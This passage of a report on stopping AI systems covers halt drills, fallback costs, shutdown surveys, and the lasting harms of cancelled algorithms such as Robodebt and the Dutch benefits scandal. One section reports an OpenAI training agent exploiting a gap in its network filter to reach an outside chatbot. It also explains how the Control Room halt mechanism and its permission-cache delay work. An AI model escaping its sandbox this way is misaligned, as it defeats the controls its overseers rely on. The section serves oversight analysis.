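| Report to decision | The first report | An authorised person orders the stop | 2 days |
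| Decision to halt | The order | The last listed instance stops | 2 minutes |
| Halt to working fallback | The halt | The fallback reaches its agreed minimum | 9 days |
| Share of instances reached | | | 11 of 12 |
| Share of normal work carried | | | 80% |

The insurer could now truthfully tell its board that it can halt its AI in two minutes. At €40,000 of harm a day, those two minutes cost about €56, and the two days spent deciding cost €80,000. Going nine days without a fallback cost €810,000 more than having one ready immediately would have, at the daily costs from the first example.

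A 30-day stop would therefore cost €1.11 million (nine days at €100,000 and 21 at €10,000) and avoid €1.2 million of harm. Stopping would be worth the cost only if managers were at least 92.5 per cent sure that the harm was real. A board that had heard only the first figure would expect them to stop on a reasonable suspicion, and might blame them for waiting. Cutting the halt from two minutes to one second would not change this calculation.

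The drill was most useful for showing where the nine days went. The team spent two days renewing expired logins to the old claims software, three adding missing rules to the manual, and four borrowing and briefing staff from other departments. Keeping the logins and manual current would cut the fallback to four days. The stop would then cost €660,000, and managers would need to be only 55 per cent sure.

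The last two rows of the table need careful reading. The insurer halted eleven of twelve instances, or 92 per cent, but if the twelfth is a document scanner that sends 30 per cent of all requests, the halt stopped only 70 per cent of use. The twelve come from the insurer's own inventory, so a product that is missing from it and still running doesn't lower the score. The provider's usage records are a better check because they should show no requests after a complete halt.

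Developers have a larger version of this problem. Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

A fallback that handles 80 per cent of the work leaves 100 claims a day undone. With 4,500 claims already waiting after nine days, the insurer would have 6,600 waiting at the end of the month. Whether that backlog is tolerable depends on which claims are in it, so the insurer should report urgent claims separately.

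Drills tend to make an organization look better prepared than it is, because staff know the date and the drill uses copies of claims, so no claimants call to complain. An unannounced drill on a holiday weekend would be a harder test of whether anyone can reach the person with the authority to stop the system.

### What surveys and tests have found

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked more than 3,400 people in such jobs how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Fifty-six per cent didn't know, 32 per cent said within an hour, and 7 per cent said longer. ISACA's *The AI security gap* reports that only 12 per cent of respondents to the same poll said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tests it regularly. A further 39 per cent didn't know whether a documented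 process exists, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*.

So at least 20 per cent of respondents believed their organisation could halt AI within an hour but did not report a regularly tested process. They make up more than half of those who expected a halt within an hour. They may be right, since blocking a chat tool can be quick, but most of these answers are probably estimates. An organisation may also be able to stop a system without the respondent knowing, since someone in a large company may never have met the team that runs the drills. ISACA sells training in AI audit and risk, so it benefits when organisations feel unprepared.

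When asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28 per cent of respondents named the board or executives and 20 per cent didn't know. These answers suggest a risk, because those responsible for a harm may be unable to stop the system causing it, as with a board that meets every two months.

All these speed figures leave out the time needed to get a fallback working after the halt, which made up nearly all of the stoppage in the insurer's drill.

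Hospitals have practised working without computers for longer than most organisations. Their record systems go down for planned upgrades as well as by accident, and wards use paper forms until the systems return. An exercise can show whether the forms are up to date and whether staff can enter the paper notes into the system correctly afterwards. But it tests only a few hours without the record system, and a hospital would have to design a separate exercise to test a month without an AI model that decides which patients get further review. The health systems in the 2026 sepsis study were apparently too dependent on their models to try such an exercise.

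Banks in the EU have to test their exit plans, but there is very little public evidence on how long a bank needs to leave an AI supplier. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that banks generally get their AI from third parties, and that the ability to act often lies outside the bank. A bank that can't stop a system without its supplier also can't measure how long stopping takes without them, so it should include the supplier in its drill, starting with a phone call to whoever is on duty there at night.

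### What OpenAI's 35 seconds measure

The best public timings come from a real failure at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, when an AI agent in training found a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

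In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for its research computers. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that monitoring software sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

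The 35 seconds cover only the time from decision to halt. They leave out the time to notice a problem, the time to decide, and any switch to a fallback, which a research job doesn't need. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives some idea of how long the earlier steps take. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, about 50 times as long as the halt, and a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that window.

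It is hard to know how much Control Room would have helped in September. If staff decided to stop the run as soon as they saw the alert and then struggled for over two hours to do it, Control Room would have removed nearly the whole delay. If they spent two hours working out what the alert meant, it would have saved half an hour at most. Organisations should record the time of the decision as well as the alert and the halt, so they can tell whether they need to speed up the decision or the shutdown.

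The system is still an improvement, especially since the earlier automatic stop had failed. It is also designed to stop model output if Control Room breaks down. Stopping is a good safe state for a laboratory, where a false stop mostly wastes time. In a hospital, every fault in the switch would cause an outage.

The figure also doesn't apply to OpenAI's customers. Control Room covers research, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down its public services. An insurer that uses an OpenAI model still has to measure how long its own halt takes.

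### Reliance as an obstacle

*Deployment Corrections* was an early paper to identify users' reliance as an obstacle to withdrawing a model. Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before much could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that withdrawal would become harder as more people adopted a model and used it for more sensitive work, and that customers and shareholders would then press the developer not to restrict it. They therefore asked developers to agree fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance and to write the right to restrict a model into their contracts.

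Events have mostly supported this. Fable 5 was easy to withdraw after being publicly available for three days, while OpenAI had to bring GPT-4o back after users protested. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes deployment corrections as one of several layers of defence and discusses the thresholds and monitoring they need.

Lawmakers have concentrated on kill switches. Stan describes a July 2026 bill that would let the US homeland security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, and a rival Senate bill that would leave that decision to the companies. In September, California's governor signed an executive order supporting a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular tests by the state. The tests are welcome, but even a perfectly reliable switch would not help a clinic that depends on a model manage without it.

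### Paying for a fallback that mostly sits idle

The usual objection to these measures is their cost. Twenty spare claims handlers at €50,000 each would cost the insurer €1 million a year. If the insurer needed one stop a decade, a one-day fallback would be worth €81,000 a year, about a twelfth of that cost, so on these figures it shouldn't hire them.

Smaller preparations can still be worthwhile. On the same assumption, each day cut from the fallback is worth €9,000 a year, so current logins and a current manual, which saved five days in the drill, are worth up to €45,000 a year. The insurer could also send 5 per cent of ordinary claims to handlers all year, which is 25 claims a day, or little more than one person's work. Doing so would keep the old software and some of the old skill in use, and give the insurer new human decisions to compare with the system's.

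Cost is also a reason to design the fallback around urgent work. If a sixth of 500 daily claims are urgent (about 83), five handlers who together settle 100 a day can deal with all of them while the rest wait. The fallback then handles only 20 per cent of the normal workload but still prevents most of the hardship.

Paying for a second supplier may be a waste if both suppliers run on the same cloud. The inventory should list each supplier's host, and at least one drill should simulate a failure of the host rather than the model. The insurer should also check where its stop switch and staff contact list are hosted, since neither helps if it is on the computers that are down.

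### A switch in the wrong hands

Anyone who can stop a system can also stop it by mistake or out of malice. An extortionist who gained control of a hospital's emergency switch could threaten to shut down its systems without stealing any data. O'Brien and colleagues say the aim is to ensure that restrictions happen when needed "but otherwise do not happen", and these two goals are in tension.

Requiring two people to agree makes misuse harder but can delay a justified stop. Suppose each authorised person has a 90 per cent chance of answering within 15 minutes, independently of the others. If the rule names two particular people, the chance that both answer in time is 81 per cent. If it accepts any two of four, the chance that at least two answer in time is 99.6 per cent. The larger group includes more people who might misuse the switch, but misuse would still require two of them to agree.

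A sensible design therefore lets one person make a small, temporary stop and requires two people for a large one. A small stop could lapse after a day unless someone with more authority renews it, so that a stop caused by a false alarm doesn't last. The insurer should log every use and keep the credentials for the switch separate from ordinary passwords.

### When stopping does more harm than running

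The most serious objection is that halting a critical service can hurt more people than its faults do. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a shutdown could cause deaths in some industries. If an AI dispatch system sends one in 200 ambulances to the wrong address, turning it off with nobody trained to take over would probably do more harm than leaving it running.

For such a system, the narrow stops matter most. Dispatchers could confirm every address by phone while the system keeps choosing the nearest ambulance. Similarly, a developer can restrict a model for everyone except safety-critical customers. But in another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the company rejects that exception because attackers could break into the exempted accounts.

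Sometimes even a fully working fallback would do more harm each day than the faulty system does. In the symbols used earlier, *r* is then greater than *h*, and no amount of practice makes a complete stop worthwhile. Instead, the organisation has to be able to repair the system while it runs and limit what it does in the meantime. The organisation should find out whether it faces this situation before the system goes live, when it can still give the AI a smaller part of the job. O'Brien and colleagues similarly conclude that, for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's involvement from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

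## What remains after a system is switched off

Several things remain after a system is switched off, including its wrong decisions. Suppose the insurer's preparations allow it to halt its claims system in two minutes and have handlers settling new claims the next morning. If the system had been making errors for six months, the claimants it wrongly refused still have no money.

| What remains | Example at the insurer | What it takes to put right |
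|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | Refusals already sent | Finding them, deciding them again and paying |
| Copied records and scores | A fraud flag in another company's files | Tracing every copy |
| Data and models the supplier keeps | A model trained on the insurer's claims | Deletion, which the insurer can't easily check |
| Rules and habits | Forms designed around what the model could read | Someone noticing that the reason for them has gone |

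Rechecking the decisions can take as long as making them did. At 500 claims a day, the system settled about 90,000 claims in six months. The insurer's original 25 handlers would need another six months to recheck them all, with nobody free for new claims. If a quarter were refusals, rechecking only those would take 45 days but would miss every overpayment. The insurer would have far fewer claims to recheck if it knew what the fault was and had logs it could search.

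Many organisations switch off a system without reviewing its past decisions or compensating the people it harmed. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. In most cases where an owner abandoned a system already in use, they found no sign that it had reconsidered past decisions, such as rejected job applications. Compensation was also rare. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people after an algorithm severely cut their home care, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

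Redress can be slow even after a government admits wrongdoing. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm, separate from SyRI, to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) cites a parliamentary inquiry that found about 26,000 families had been wrongly accused, and government reports from 2021 that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. Johnson and colleagues, however, write that the government paid €30,000 to all of the families. The accounts may differ because the government had promised the money to everyone but was paying slowly. Money also couldn't undo all of the harm. After the accusations pushed families into financial trouble, youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases.

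### Grades that an algorithm had shaped

In 2020 the pandemic led British exam boards to cancel A-levels, the school-leaving exams that students in more than 160 countries use to apply to university. For *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, most of them twice, about what replaced the exams.

The boards asked teachers to estimate each student's grade in each subject and to rank the students with no ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, partly according to how earlier students at the same school had done. One board, Cambridge, published the results on 11 August. Students protested around the world, and on 17 August the board withdrew the adjusted grades and promised that nobody would get less than the teacher's estimate. All 33 students' grades stayed the same or improved.

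The reversal was very fast, but the teachers never regraded the students. They had ranked students without ties because the algorithm required it, and they all told the researchers that they would have graded differently without the ranking. Many had also expected the algorithm to raise their estimates, because teachers in Bangladesh customarily mark practice exams harshly to make students work harder. Withdrawing the algorithm did not remove any harshness that had got into the estimates.

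Some of the estimates also rested on poor evidence. Few of the schools kept careful records of past work, so many hurriedly set online practice papers, which many students answered with the official marking schemes open. Regrading everyone from scratch might have been fairer, but the same lack of records would have made it difficult.

The interviews are good evidence of how the ranking affected teachers' judgement, but they can't show how many final grades it changed. They began about a year after the events. In the second round, the researchers also prompted interviewees with the idea of an "imprint", which may have encouraged them to find one. A better test would have been to ask teachers to regrade a sample of students with ties allowed.

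The insurer could easily have the same problem. If its model required exactly one cause of damage per claim, handlers will have spent years recording damage from a flood caused by a storm as either storm damage or flood damage. The new system, or the handlers who take over, will work from those records.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's income for a period from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period, and compared the result with what the person had reported. The scheme treated anyone who couldn't explain a difference as owing a debt.

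A person who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have earned A$26,000. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would appear to have been earning money while on benefits, even after reporting everything correctly.

Robodebt used no machine learning, only a division and a comparison. It is still relevant to AI systems because the lasting damage came from acting on the output hundreds of thousands of times, which an organisation can do with any automated system. Robodebt should have been easier to reverse in one respect than a decision system built on a language model, because once officials knew that a debt rested on averaging, they knew what was wrong with it. An insurer whose model refused claims for no clear reason would have to examine each refused claim.

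The government had warnings from the start. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), lawyers in the social services department raised doubts in late 2014 about whether averaging was lawful. In February 2015 ministers received a document saying that the law would need to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said it would not and did not mention averaging. Tribunals later rejected averaged debts in many cases. Justice Beach wrote that the unlawfulness had certainly become clear by 2017, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

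| | Australian dollars |
|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people | At least 1,763 million |
| Money collected from about 381,000 of them | About 751 million |
| Refunds agreed in 2020 | 751 million |
| Further payment under the first settlement, approved in 2021 | About 112 million |
| Second settlement, agreed in 2025 and approved in June 2026 | Up to 548.5 million |

The refund figure comes from The Conversation, which describes the 112 million as interest. The second settlement followed a public inquiry that uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known. The settlement includes A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

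On top of returning the money, the Australian government will have paid up to A$660.5 million, or 88 cents for every dollar it unlawfully collected through Robodebt. It had expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Working out who is owed what is itself expensive. About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so administration could cost A$480 per person. Many will choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750. The administrator has to separate debts based wholly on averaging from those that officials later recalculated another way, which is possible only because the government still has the records.

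The last Robodebt compensation payments are due by the end of July 2028. The scheme ran for four years and four months, so compensating people will have taken twice as long. Some of the harm cannot be repaired. The settlement has a category for people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death.

### Copies, successors and habits

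An organisation that wants to remove a false record has to find everyone who received it. EU data protection law gives people a right to have data about them erased in some circumstances, but *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out that the law does not specify how thoroughly the data must be deleted. French regulators fined the retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for deactivating accounts while keeping the data. Swedish regulators fined Google €7 million for passing removal requests on to the websites that had published the material.

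If the insurer gave a false fraud flag to another company, its position is clearer than Google's. Under EU law, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must generally tell whoever it disclosed the data to. The insurer can do this only if it recorded who received the flag, and the other company may already have acted on it.

Suppliers can also sell a system elsewhere after one customer drops it. Johnson and colleagues describe PredPol, a company whose software predicts where crime will happen. Cities including Palo Alto ended their contracts, but dozens of others were still customers. The Los Angeles police also stopped using the software, which did nothing for people in the cities that kept it. A month later the company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 another police technology firm, SoundThinking, acquired some of its intellectual property.

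There is much less evidence about lingering habits. Frimpong argues that staff may go on using a system's categories and rules of thumb after it is switched off, and gives the example of an experimental hiring tool that Amazon dropped because it marked down women's CVs. But as Frimpong acknowledges, nobody has published an independent account of whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters judge applicants. The idea is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing recruiters who had used such a tool with colleagues who hadn't.

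### Why organisations give systems up

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They asked experts and searched news and government documents in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and found 61 such systems. They then studied 12 in depth and interviewed 23 people.

About half of the 61 cancellations involved systems already in use. Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, critical media coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. Most cases had several causes. Another 18 of the 61 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition, so they provide little evidence of how hard it is to remove a system that people depend on.

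Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms, of which 24 had been abandoned somewhere. They deliberately included the other 16, which were still in use. The process they describe typically begins when outsiders discover a system or its harm. Critics then gather evidence, publicise it and confront the owner, who decides whether to repair or abandon the system. The last phase is the system's "death", which includes whatever the owner does about past harm.

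Chatbots and other stand-alone products were much easier to abandon than algorithms built into official decisions. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for care, officials had to train human assessors quickly. The court cases also took years, and the lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) found 91 abandoned systems among the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and 85 per cent of the 91 had already been deployed. The share is probably lower for AI projects in general, because projects that fail in development seldom make the news. The researchers also surveyed practitioners to find such projects. They conclude that organisations often abandon AI for reasons other than ethics, which may include cost, weak performance or a change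 of priorities.

A more serious problem with all these samples is that a list of cancelled systems leaves out the ones nobody could cancel. Suppose other work depends heavily on 50 of 100 harmful systems, and organisations cancel 5 of those 50 and 30 of the other 50. Someone who studied only the 35 cancelled systems would find six without heavy dependence for every one with it, and might conclude that dependence is rarely an obstacle. Johnson and colleagues reduced this problem by including systems that were still running. But they chose well-documented cases that somebody had campaigned against, so their 24 out of 40 is not a success rate.

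*The Law of Stop* avoids part of the problem by starting from incidents of AI harm instead of cancelled systems. It used two language models to classify some 1,400 incidents and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 it kept. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The 80 per cent may be too high, since news reports of an incident may not mention a later shutdown. Still, the figure suggests that the cancelled systems in the other studies are exceptions.

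### Orders to delete a model

A contract can require a supplier to return or delete a customer's data. If the supplier has already trained a model on the data, deleting the files does not change the model. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that a company allowed to keep such a model has little reason to obey the law, because taking the data and paying a penalty can cost less than buying a licence.

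The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can make a company delete both unlawfully obtained data and the models built with it, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz (2024) traces it to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, 90 days to delete any model it had developed even partly with illegally collected user data. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel consider the remedy a strong deterrent, because a complex model can take years and millions of dollars to build.

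The remedy has several limits. The FTC has obtained it mostly through settlements, and Gesser and colleagues note that companies often agree to terms that a court might not have imposed. The remedy depends on how the company got its data, so it wouldn't apply to a lawfully trained model that refuses valid claims. It also leaves the model's past decisions in place. An outsider can't easily confirm that every copy is gone, and if the company has published the weights, other people's copies will survive. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) observes that nobody knows how the FTC would treat such a company.

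A deletion order can also hurt customers who did nothing wrong. If the insurer's supplier received an order with the same deadline as Everalbum's, the insurer would have at most 90 days to move its 40 workflows to another model.

The FTC now seems less inclined to require companies to delete data and models. Such deletion was common in its privacy settlements under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency until January 2025, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. A later settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas, over how they handled data, required no deletion. In December 2025 the agency also cancelled an order that had banned Rytr from offering an AI tool for writing reviews, as Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports. This is only indirect evidence about model deletion, because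 the order banned a service. Commissioner Mark Meador has said that all options remain "on the table", provided that the remedy solves the problem.
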